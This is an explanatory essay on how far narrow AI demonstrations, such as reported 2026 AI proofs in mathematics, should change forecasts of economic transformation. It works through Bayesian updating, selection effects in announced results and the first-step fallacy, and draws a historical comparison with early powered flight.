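# How narrow AI breakthroughs shape expectations of general technological change

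## What a narrow demonstration is, and what it could tell us about wider change

A narrow demonstration is a public result showing that a machine can do one specific, hard thing. The first powered flight in 1903 was one, and a computer's proof of a famous theorem is another. Such results attract wide attention, but most people's expectations for the economy and daily life barely change. Whether that reaction is reasonable depends on what people can learn about a technology from a single feat, and on how a working technology comes to affect a whole society.

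A clear case comes from the last weeks of 2026. On 20 November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the newsletter Understanding AI calls the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Two weeks later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 industrialised countries, published new forecasts for the world economy. It expects growth of 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, slightly below the growth of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). A year earlier the OECD (2025) had forecast 3.1% for 2027. Its 2027 forecast for the United States rose by more, from 1.9% to 2.4%, but its US forecast for 2028 is only 2.2%, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock*.

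The OECD attributed its latest upgrade to a strong third quarter, government support, and a boom in AI-related investment and trade. These reasons have little to do with new AI capabilities. Spending on data centres counts towards output whether or not the machines inside them prove useful. The September forecast for world growth in 2027 was 3.0%, according to Reuters' *OECD expects AI boom to help offset Middle East energy shock for now* (2026), so the forecast stayed within three tenths of a point over twelve months. Other forecasters expect much the same. The 32 who answered the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) put US growth between 2.1% and 2.4% a year from 2026 to 2029.

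The December figures are weak evidence of how OECD economists judged the proof itself, because two weeks is a short time to rework a world forecast. They are better evidence about the year as a whole, when striking AI results kept arriving and growth forecasts stayed close to normal.

### Three separate beliefs

Someone who hears about a narrow AI feat may believe that it happened, that the technology behind it is generally capable, and that the technology will soon change the economy. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

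Whether the feat happened is usually the easiest question to settle. Witnesses can see whether an aeroplane leaves the ground. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that in the Riemann case, two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof within a day.

General capability is harder to judge, because one success shows what a machine can do on only one of the many tasks it might face. Understanding AI gives two readings of the proof: AI may be close to superintelligence, or the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same models could still struggle to plan a wedding. The research institute RAND modelled two similar possibilities as stylised scenarios, without predicting either. In the "Tool World", AI progress takes the form of narrow systems that make people more productive, while in the "Agent World" something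 like artificial general intelligence (AGI) emerges. Definitions of AGI vary, but it roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. RAND's simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster.

For a narrow AI breakthrough to change the economy, someone has to build products that use it, firms have to buy them and reorganise around them, and the tasks that speed up have to make up enough of the economy to matter. A person can therefore consistently accept that the breakthrough happened and doubt that the economy will soon look different.

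Some people go further and accept that AI is generally capable, but still expect slow economic change. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously", and added that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", since people will need a long time to use it properly. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, and says this isn't because he is pessimistic about the models. On top of 2% growth, an extra half point would make an economy about 16% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been, though hardly anyone would notice the difference from one year to the next.

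Economists as a group hold a milder version of the same view. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but their median growth forecast was still 2.5% a year. The researchers also observe that debates about AI and the economy often merge questions that need separate answers: whether capabilities will advance, how the economy will respond if they do, and which policies would then be best.

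The economist Tom Cunningham, on the blog tecunningham (2026), disputes that one can easily believe in general AI capability without also expecting economic change. He assumes that AI labour and human labour are interchangeable. In his example, potential output doubles every year, reaching 32 times its starting level after five years. Even if regulation and slow adoption let the economy close only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a pace at which a fixed gap would take twenty years to halve, actual output would be well above double its starting level by the fifth year and would roughly double every year after that. If a bottleneck (a task that does not get faster and so holds back the rest) prevents this, Cunningham concludes that AGI has not yet arrived.

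Much of this dispute is about what "generally capable" means. Cowen applied the term AGI to a model that answered questions impressively well, while Cunningham reserves it for AI that can fully substitute for workers. The more someone means by "generally capable", the harder it is for them to believe AI is generally capable and still forecast normal growth. Believing that AI has produced one proof is much easier to reconcile with that forecast.

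A technology does not have to be general to matter economically. The shipping container had one narrow use and still transformed world trade.

### From capability to use

Capability means what a system can do when someone tests it. A model that answers hard legal questions correctly has that capability even if no lawyer ever uses it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use after someone has shown that it works, as when most law firms adopt the same research software. A general-purpose technology is one that most industries use and that prompts further inventions; electricity is the standard example. General technological change is change large enough to affect growth, employment or daily life across a whole society, such as the electrification of factories and homes in the twentieth century.

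A laboratory result also has to be turned into something people want before it reaches ordinary use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan divides this path into invention, innovation and diffusion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation. Diffusion begins with early adopters, such as individuals who use AI to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt to what the products allow. A review in the law journal Jotwell applies these stages to legal practice, where a new language model is the invention, a research tool that runs on it is the innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. According to the reviewer, Narayanan and Kapoor count most advances in generative AI so far as invention, with a little innovation, and think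 diffusion is still a long way off.

Mathematical proofs and benchmark scores are both at the invention end of this path. Narayanan warns that evaluating a model does not show whether products made from it are useful.

How far AI has spread depends on what one counts. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) reports that 40% of US employees use AI at work, double the share in 2023, and notes that the internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. Citing a new OECD survey, the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, says in The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* that fewer than 10% of individuals use AI for work daily and that most firms adopting it have not reorganised their processes around it. The two findings are compatible, since the first counts any use by American employees and the second counts daily use across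 a wider population. AI seems to have spread quickly but not yet to be used intensively. Xinhua reports an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, provided that people use it more widely and more intensively.

### Forecasts and the people who make them

To find out whether a demonstration has changed anyone's expectations, researchers need those expectations in a form they can compare over time. They can use probability forecasts, which give the chance that a claim will turn out to be true by a stated date. Before the Riemann proof, for example, a group of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, a set of famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of the year. The proof alone does not show that 10% was a bad forecast. About one in ten of the things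 a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 10% will happen, so it takes a long run of forecasts to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

The people who gave that 10% were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Karger and colleagues apply the label to anyone who finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or who later performed very well on the public website Good Judgment Open. Earlier research found that their accuracy persisted over several years. But they earned that record on geopolitical questions, and skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to predicting technology. AI systems now make geopolitical forecasts too, and *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) cites work by the Forecasting Research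 Institute in which AI did better than humans at them.

Forecasting platforms collect such predictions from anyone who wants to make them. On Metaculus, one of the best known, each question has written rules for deciding the answer. Users enter a probability, or a range of dates or quantities, and can revise it whenever they like. The site combines the entries into a community forecast and scores users once the answer is known. It also keeps each question's history, so anyone can compare the community forecast from the week before an event with the one from the week after. Prediction markets serve a similar purpose, but their users trade contracts that pay out if a predicted event happens.

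An unconditional forecast is what a person expects, all things considered, while a conditional forecast is what they expect if a specified event or scenario occurs. Karger and colleagues collected both kinds. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked respondents how likely each scenario was and what would happen to the economy in each. The scenarios described only AI's capabilities. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, and in the rapid one it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents also read a reminder that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay AI's use in practice.

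Simple arithmetic links the two kinds. With a single scenario S:

expected growth = P(S) × (growth if S) + (1 − P(S)) × (growth if not S)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a world of very capable AI, and expects economic growth of 4% in that world and 2% otherwise. Their overall growth forecast is 2.4%. A demonstration then persuades them to double the chance to 40%, which raises the forecast only to 2.8%. If they instead expected 20% growth in the world of very capable AI, the same demonstration would raise their forecast from 5.6% to 9.2%. The forecaster learns equally much about AI in both cases. The forecasts rise by different amounts because of the forecaster's assumption about how much the economy would grow with very capable AI, which the demonstration did nothing to inform. A growth forecast may therefore hardly move even when the forecaster's view of the technology has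 changed a lot.

### Two ways to be wrong

An update is the change in someone's probability for a claim after new evidence, and it can be too small or too large. People update too little if they treat each new feat as a special case and never ask what the cases have in common. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to generalise to anything one can definitely test, including the improvement of AI itself. If Yudkowsky is right, people who treated the proof as only a mathematical result updated too little. People update too much if they conclude from a proof that the machine could run a hospital, or that economic growth will surge next year. The same person can make both mistakes, for instance by overestimating what a system can do today and underestimating how much its successors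 will change the economy in twenty years.

We cannot tell from an unchanged forecast which of these errors occurred, or whether there was one. The forecaster may have overlooked the feat, judged it irrelevant to growth, or already expected it and so had little to learn from it. Cowen gave this last reason for expecting markets to ignore o3, saying that prices already reflected rapid progress in AI. The evidence therefore has to be checked for both errors, and each kind of evidence can miss something different.

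Probability theory provides a way to calculate how far a given result should change a belief, once someone has supplied the numbers. History offers cases with known outcomes, such as powered flight, although people are less likely to remember demonstrations that led nowhere. Researchers can also run experiments in which they show different people different evidence and measure how far each group generalises from it, though usually in an artificial setting with small stakes.

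Dated forecasts are hard to rewrite afterwards. Surveys that return to the same people are especially useful because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, they may help to distinguish real changes in belief from noise. But many of the most important forecasts are about 2030 or 2050 and cannot be scored yet. Market prices add evidence from people with money at risk. Standard theory implies that long-term interest rates should rise if investors come to expect much faster growth, but rates also respond to inflation and government borrowing, both of which were high in 2026. Researchers can now study whether that year's mathematical proofs lead people to revise their beliefs, before anyone knows who is right.

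## How far one demonstration should move a forecast

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities named after an eighteenth-century British cleric, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. In the odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, new evidence multiplies the odds:

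odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2035. The forecaster also thinks that an AI system has a 60% chance of proving a certain famous theorem this year if the transformation is coming, and 30% if it is not. The system then proves the theorem. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and the forecast rises from 10% to about 18%.

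Now suppose the forecaster had thought the proof almost certain, with a 95% chance if the transformation is coming and 90% if it is not. The ratio is barely above 1, so the forecast rises only to about 10.5%. The proof is just as impressive, but it would probably have happened in either case. If the proof had instead been a real surprise, with a 6% chance if the transformation is coming and 1% if it is not, the forecast would jump to 40%.

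| Chance of the feat if transformation is coming | Chance if it is not | Forecast after the feat | Forecast if the feat fails to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 6% | 1% | 40% | 9.5% |

Choosing the likelihoods is the hard part, because nobody has a sample of economies that AI did and did not transform. A doctor, by contrast, can take a medical test's error rates from past patients' records. Two people can therefore apply the rule correctly and reach very different forecasts. The rule at least helps them see whether they disagree about the starting probability or about what the feat indicates.

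### When the feat does not happen

The last column of the table follows from the same rule. In the first case, the chance of no proof this year was 40% if the transformation is coming and 70% if it is not, so if the year ends without a proof, the forecast has to fall to about 6%. At the start of the year, the forecaster saw a 33% chance of ending it at 18% and a 67% chance of ending it at 6%. The average of these forecasts, weighted by their chances, is the original 10%.

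*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on this rule, gives an example of people breaking it. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee described witch trials in which an evil life counted as proof of guilt and so did a good one, because witches were supposed to pretend to be good. A commentator who reads every AI success as a sign of imminent transformation, and every failure as a short delay, reasons the same way. So does a sceptic who dismisses each success as a trick and takes each failure as confirmation.

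A person who would stay at 10% whatever happened is consistent, but they must think the feat is equally likely whether or not the transformation is coming. They may have good grounds for that, but it is a claim about the world that they should be able to defend. By contrast, someone who shrugs at a proof because they confidently expected it should cut their forecast nearly in half if the feat fails, as the second row of the table shows. It is therefore useful to ask anyone unmoved by a success how they would have reacted to a failure.

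### From the feat to a changed economy

A simple model treats the path from a proof to a changed economy as a chain of three links: the technology is general, so that the ability behind the proof carries over to other kinds of work; businesses adopt it widely; and wide adoption has a large effect on the economy as a whole. Suppose a second forecaster gives a 50% chance to generality, a 50% chance to wide adoption if the technology is general, and a 20% chance to a large aggregate effect if adoption is wide. The chance of the whole chain is

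0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5%

This forecaster then raises the first number, the probability that AI is general, from 0.5 to 0.8 because of a proof. The forecast rises from 5% to 8% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2). Even certainty that AI is general would raise it only to 10%.

To raise the probability that AI is general from 50% to 80%, the proof has to be four times as likely if AI is general as if it is not, say 80% against 20%. This is a likelihood ratio of 4. But in this example, nine out of ten worlds with general AI still have an ordinary economy, because adoption or its effects fall short, and the proof is just as likely in those worlds as in the ones where the economy is transformed. Its likelihood ratio as evidence for transformation is therefore only about 1.65.

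The three numbers can be multiplied even if the links depend on one another, because each probability already assumes that the previous link holds. But leaving the second and third numbers unchanged when the first one rises is risky. A more capable system may be easier to adopt, since it needs less help to fit into a business, and it may also remove some of the bottlenecks to growth. If the other two numbers rise to 0.7 and 0.4 along with the first, the product is about 22%, more than four times the starting figure. Tom Cunningham argues that AI able to replace workers fully must change the economy, which amounts to setting the last two probabilities close to 1. Tyler Cowen, who called o3 AGI and still expects slow growth, gives the first link a high probability and the last a low one.

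The example can also mislead because it covers only one route to a changed economy. A narrow technology might have a large effect without ever becoming general, as the shipping container did. A forecaster can also make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps. Multiplying the chances of ten steps at 80% each gives 11%, but people who draw up such lists may forget that success at the early steps usually makes the later ones more likely.

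### When a small update is reasonable

People often have a good reason to update only slightly, because they expected the feat. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for posing problems, had posed the question. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, had included it in a list of the top ten on 16 April. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Bloom recalls that he believed AI would eventually make progress on at least a couple of the ten, but did not expect it a month later.

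For Bloom, then, the disproof was fairly weak evidence that AI could ever do such work and much stronger evidence about how soon it would, which matters for any forecast with a date. Other mathematicians had more to learn. One of them, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, thought that anyone in the field who had not been using the latest models should be surprised. The same announcement can therefore justify a large update for one person and almost none for a colleague. It is easy to claim afterwards to have expected a result, so the claim is more convincing from people who wrote their forecasts down.

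A feat is also weaker evidence if someone picked it out of many attempts. Suppose one AI system can solve 1% of the open problems in some field and another can solve 10%. If each tries one problem that outsiders chose in advance, the stronger system is ten times as likely to succeed, so a success is good evidence of a strong system. But if each tries 300 problems and its developer announces one success if there are any, the weaker system has a 95% chance of solving at least one and the stronger system is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 1.05. Readers need to know how many attempts failed in order to recover the lost information.

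Developers often leave out their systems' failures. OpenAI released solutions to 372 problems in October 2026 after posing about 4,000 to its agents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), but it did not release data on which ones the agents had failed to solve. Two months earlier, when the company announced ten results that had each cost less than $2,000, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Published ratios can also mislead. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project that screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open and reported 13 results. Some of the 13 were solutions already in the literature, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open, so 13 out of 700 is not a success rate.

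*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures how often AI models can settle open mathematical conjectures. It quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that successes are announced and failures are not, and calls the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Bloom chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty before any model tried them. Each of five models then had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five, while 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed.

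How much the failures matter depends on the question. Bloom included a conjecture only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, so two successes are enough to show that AI can do mathematics of that quality, but not that it would usually solve a hard problem it was given. Selection is also less of a worry when the problem was already famous, like the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody chose it after seeing which problems AI could solve.

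Finally, the task itself may be unusual, because proofs are hard to find but can be very easy to check, particularly if they are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that with a 3% success rate and $300 per attempt, a solution costs roughly $10,000, which may be modest for an important open problem. The cost stays this low only because the software automatically rejects the other 97% of attempts. A hospital could not use a system that gave the right diagnosis 3% of the time if it had no easy way to tell which diagnoses were right.

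Easy checking also helps in training. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that models can learn from their mistakes in mathematics because answers are right or wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, therefore offers two readings of the October results. They might be a real step towards AGI, or the product of Lean and synthetic training data in a field where checking is easy, "with no generality whatsoever". We would expect to see the proofs under either reading, so they are not enough to show which is right. Marcus complains that OpenAI has not disclosed the information that could, such as how it trained the model and how often the model failed.

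The objection that mathematics is a special case because proofs can be checked automatically has limits. Not every success required a Lean checker. OpenAI's model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, wrote its proofs without any tools, as Willison noted at the time. Some economically important work can also be checked automatically, especially software, because programmers can run tests on code. Teaching and management mostly can't be checked this way, so success in mathematics is better evidence of future progress in programming than in those fields.

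### Ten proofs from one model

A long series of feats, each weak evidence by itself, can remain weak evidence when one model produced them all. The ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 ranged from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography, but OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits all of them to an internal version of a single model, Astra. If the first forecaster, who started at 10%, gave each result a likelihood ratio of 2, ten doublings would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the forecast to 99%. That calculation wrongly treats the ten results as independent evidence.

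The forecaster mistakenly uses the same likelihoods for all ten results. After the first result, they know that this model can do research mathematics, so a second result is likely whether or not a transformation is coming. Suppose the first result has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each of the other nine has the same ratio as the well-expected proof, 0.95 to 0.90. Together, the ten results then raise the forecast to about 27%, which is a substantial change but still far from near certainty.

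The October release was larger, and its results were even more closely connected. Its 372 groups of results came from one unreleased model, mostly by the same method, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The number and variety of the results are good evidence of breadth within mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about work outside it, because the model could produce all 372 groups while lacking an ability that other work requires. Results within a field can also be correlated. Seven of the problems in the Erdős benchmark concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that one new insight might conceivably solve all seven, though they would find this surprising.

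A further success is stronger evidence if the attempt could easily have failed even though earlier ones succeeded. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and an OpenAI researcher quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* described the two approaches as a bit different. The second success made it less likely that the first had depended on a technique only one company had. But both companies used large language models on the same six problems, which limits how much the second result adds. Forecasters would learn more about general ability if an AI system ran a small company well for a year, with slow and ambiguous feedback, than if it proved another hundred theorems.

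Failures are correlated as well. Four of the models in the Erdős benchmark failed at all 68 conjectures, for a total of 272 failures. A sceptic who treated these as independent evidence would have been almost certain that the fifth model would fail too.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s, decades before the proofs of 2026, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that optimism about AI rested on a "first step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) explains in *A History of First Step Fallacies* that people who commit it have already assumed the last step will succeed. A researcher with limited early success may have overlooked a serious problem further along, just as someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on.

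In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists a version of this as the first of four fallacies that lead to overconfidence about AI. In her version, people assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so when a machine does something amazing in one area, they conclude that the field is that much closer to general AI. Her examples of supposed first steps include the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She also quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to treating the first monkey that climbed a tree as progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus and Mitchell both argue that people overlook the obstacle of common sense, the everyday knowledge that humans use without noticing it.

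The fallacy confuses two conditional probabilities. Early successes are very likely if general AI is coming, but they don't show that it is likely to come, because they may be just as common in research programmes that later get stuck. Monkeys would climb trees whether or not any monkey would ever reach the moon, so seeing one climb a tree has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast.

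This is a good argument against treating a first step as a guarantee. Showing that a first step is no evidence at all is much harder, because the feat would have to be exactly as likely on a path that leads nowhere as on one that leads to the goal. Dreyfus comes close to this stronger claim, writing that there is no reason to think we are making progress towards AI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a weaker claim in the more recent *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They define AGI by flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and maintain that impressive performance on particular tasks "is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence". That may well be true, but evidence that is insufficient to establish a claim can still make it twice as likely.

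Critics of AI have also been wrong about where the obstacles lie. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that one could not reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

### First steps that led on

Some first steps did lead to further progress, and the line of language models that includes GPT-3 has advanced a great deal since Mitchell wrote. In 2021, according to Mint, OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a test of basic mathematics on which a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts, and in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems. Most were easy problems that few people had tried, and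 some turned out to have known solutions. The unit distance disproof followed four months later.

The perceptron, a simple learning machine, is an older and more ambiguous case. When the US Navy demonstrated it in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Funding and enthusiasm later collapsed. But the perceptron was a rudimentary precursor of today's neural networks, which Mitchell describes as rising to prominence around 2010. Anyone who concluded from the demonstration that learning machines would eventually matter was right, but would have been badly wrong to forecast transformation by 1975.

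These cases show that a first step can lead to further progress, but not how often it does. People remember GPT-3 and the perceptron partly because of what came later, and the same selection problem affects announcements of proofs. It is better to ask which features of a demonstration make further progress more likely. The most informative feature is probably the method behind it.

If engineers build a system for one task, its success mainly shows that the task can be solved with that much specialised effort, which could easily be true whether or not general AI is near. A model that succeeds at a task nobody designed it for may well be able to do other things, so its success has a higher likelihood ratio for generality. In the earlier chain, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 required a ratio of 4, which a purpose-built theorem prover could hardly justify.

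AI for mathematics moved from specialised systems to general-purpose ones within a year. *When machines do math*, in The Indian Express, reports that Google DeepMind earned a silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad with specialised theorem-proving systems. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. OpenAI also emphasises that the unit distance disproof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, rather than one trained specifically for mathematics or equipped with software to search through proof strategies. A forecaster interested in the wider economy can learn more from the model's generality than from the geometric result.

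*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of method more directly. It tests what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise in a field. In the h1 system, an ordinary language model writes a proof in Lean, receives the checker's errors, analyses them and tries again, with no instructions on how to divide up the problem. With the same underlying model, this simple loop often matched or beat elaborate systems in which people had designed the planning and the division of labour, at similar or lower cost. GPT-5.2 in the simple loop solved the hardest problem of a 2025 university contest for $81.52, whereas another team had used a hand-designed workflow with a budget of $1,000 on the same problem.

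The result supports the view that ability in formal mathematics now comes mainly from the general model rather than the system built around it. But the result also depends on easy checking. Some successful runs went through more than a thousand rounds of reflection, which is possible only if the model keeps getting reliable feedback that it has not finished. Moalla and colleagues suggest that the lesson plausibly extends to "other structured environments", which is a narrower claim than saying it extends to most jobs.

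A developer can also train a general-purpose model unusually hard on mathematics, so the label "general-purpose" does not show how widely the ability extends. Forecasters can test this directly by giving the same model work that is hard to check. If mathematical scores rise from one model to the next while performance on such work stays flat, the proofs should count mostly as evidence about mathematics. If both rise, forecasters have reason to raise their estimate for the first link of the chain and to reconsider the other two.

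## Powered flight, 1901 to 1914

We know what followed the first powered flights, so we can ask who judged them well and on what evidence. We can't yet do the same for the proofs of 2026, because nobody yet knows how far the abilities behind them extend. People doubted different things about flight at different times. Some doubted that Wilbur and Orville Wright had flown, others doubted that aeroplanes would be of much use, and several people were right about one of these questions and wrong about the other. Popular accounts usually leave out these differences and say that the brothers flew in 1903 and a complacent world refused to notice until 1908.

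### Before the first flight

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. He recalled this in a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, which Great Aviation Quotes reproduces. His account is consistent with that summer's tests at Kitty Hawk, on the North Carolina coast, where the brothers' larger glider flew badly. Lancaster (2026), in *The Wright Brothers built this plane*, explains that they concluded some of the published calculations they relied on were wrong. They built a wind tunnel, made their own measurements, and had a glider that worked well by the autumn of 1902. Wilbur's pessimism was understandable, but his estimate was 25 times too long, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has since used it to argue that even the builders of a technology may not see how close it is.

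Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and one of the most respected scientists in the United States, made a more careful case against flight. *Is the Airship Coming?*, his magazine article of September 1901, compares two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger machine has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought inventors would need a new metal or a new force to carry a man.

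The geometry is correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 41% faster if it has enough power. Engines were becoming much lighter for the power they produced. Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised the Wrights, reported that the steam engine of an 1852 airship weighed 462 pounds and produced three horsepower (Chanute, 1904). The Wrights' petrol engine of 1903 weighed 152 pounds and produced twelve horsepower, so it weighed about a twelfth as much per horsepower.

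A light engine was not enough. The French inventor Clément Ader's machine failed in 1897 even though its steam engine weighed only about 7 pounds per horsepower. Chanute blamed poor stability for that failure and for those of two other well-funded inventors, Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley. Newcomb had focused on materials and power, but the main obstacle was control. The Wrights started with control. Their central idea, according to American Heritage's *The First To Fly* (2024), was to twist the wings so that one side lifted more than the other and the pilot could level a tilting machine. They spent three years practising on gliders before they added a motor.

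Newcomb also attacked the optimists' reasoning. He wrote that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was not a sound inference about a wonder that people had long sought and never found. This objection resembles Hubert Dreyfus's complaint about first steps, and it is good logic, since steamships and telegraphs were weak evidence about flight. But Newcomb's calculation was also weaker evidence than he supposed, because it covered only the designs he had thought of. He doubted the aeroplane more than flight itself. In an October 1903 passage quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it quite likely that new natural forces would carry people between continents within the century.

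Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown steam-driven models for about three quarters of a mile in 1896. His full-sized machine crashed into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, a *New York Times* editorial, called the October attempt a "ridiculous fiasco" and suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to produce a machine that really flew. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes this forecast. On 10 December the *Times* advised Langley to stop wasting his time, and Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) points out that the Wrights flew a week later.

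The two crashes were closely correlated evidence because they involved the same machine. Chanute thought the launching gear had caused both. If he was right, the second crash added little to the first, and neither was strong evidence about a different machine launched in a different way.

### From Kitty Hawk to a cow pasture

On 17 December 1903 the Wrights made four flights at Kitty Hawk into a strong winter wind. The first covered 120 feet in 12 seconds and the last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. Five local people watched, and one took a photograph.

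Most newspaper readers heard nothing about the flights, or heard something false. A telegraph operator leaked the Wright brothers' telegram home to a reporter in Norfolk, Virginia, who wrote the story without speaking to an eyewitness. The article described a flight of three miles that ended with a cry of "Eureka", and is reprinted in part in Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*. The reporter offered the story to 21 other newspapers. Five bought it, and only three American newspapers in all carried the news the next morning. The Wrights issued a correction in January 1904 but did not reveal how the machine worked.

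Even people who believed the reports could miss their importance. In 1901 the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont steered a small airship, held up by gas, over a seven-mile course in Paris in half an hour. An editor who did not distinguish an airship from an aeroplane could accept everything the Wrights said and still think they were far behind, as they were in distance. Their flights mattered because they were made in an aeroplane. Chanute reported that French experts thought airships had nearly reached their limit of speed for the time being, and he expected aeroplanes to become much faster.

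In 1904 the Wright brothers moved their experiments to a cow pasture eight miles from their home in Dayton, Ohio, beside an electric railway and two roads. They invited the Dayton and Cincinnati newspapers to watch a flight on 23 May, asking them not to take pictures or write sensational reports. About a dozen reporters came. The wind dropped, the engine misfired, and the machine slid off the end of its track without rising. Two or three reporters came back and saw it travel about 60 feet through the air. They wrote friendly articles and never returned. In a short item that June, Scientific American remarked on the "great secrecy" surrounding one of the trials but treated the Kitty Hawk flight as a success.

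The flights improved after the reporters had left. On 20 September 1904 Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies and edited a magazine about bees, watched the Wrights' machine fly its first full circle. He called it "one of the grandest sights, if not the grandest sight, of my life", and published his account in his magazine on 1 January 1905. Root sent the article to the editor of *Scientific American* with permission to reprint it, but the editor did not use it. An accurate eyewitness report of controlled flight therefore appeared a year before the most famous expressions of doubt, but few engineers or generals read the magazine that printed it.

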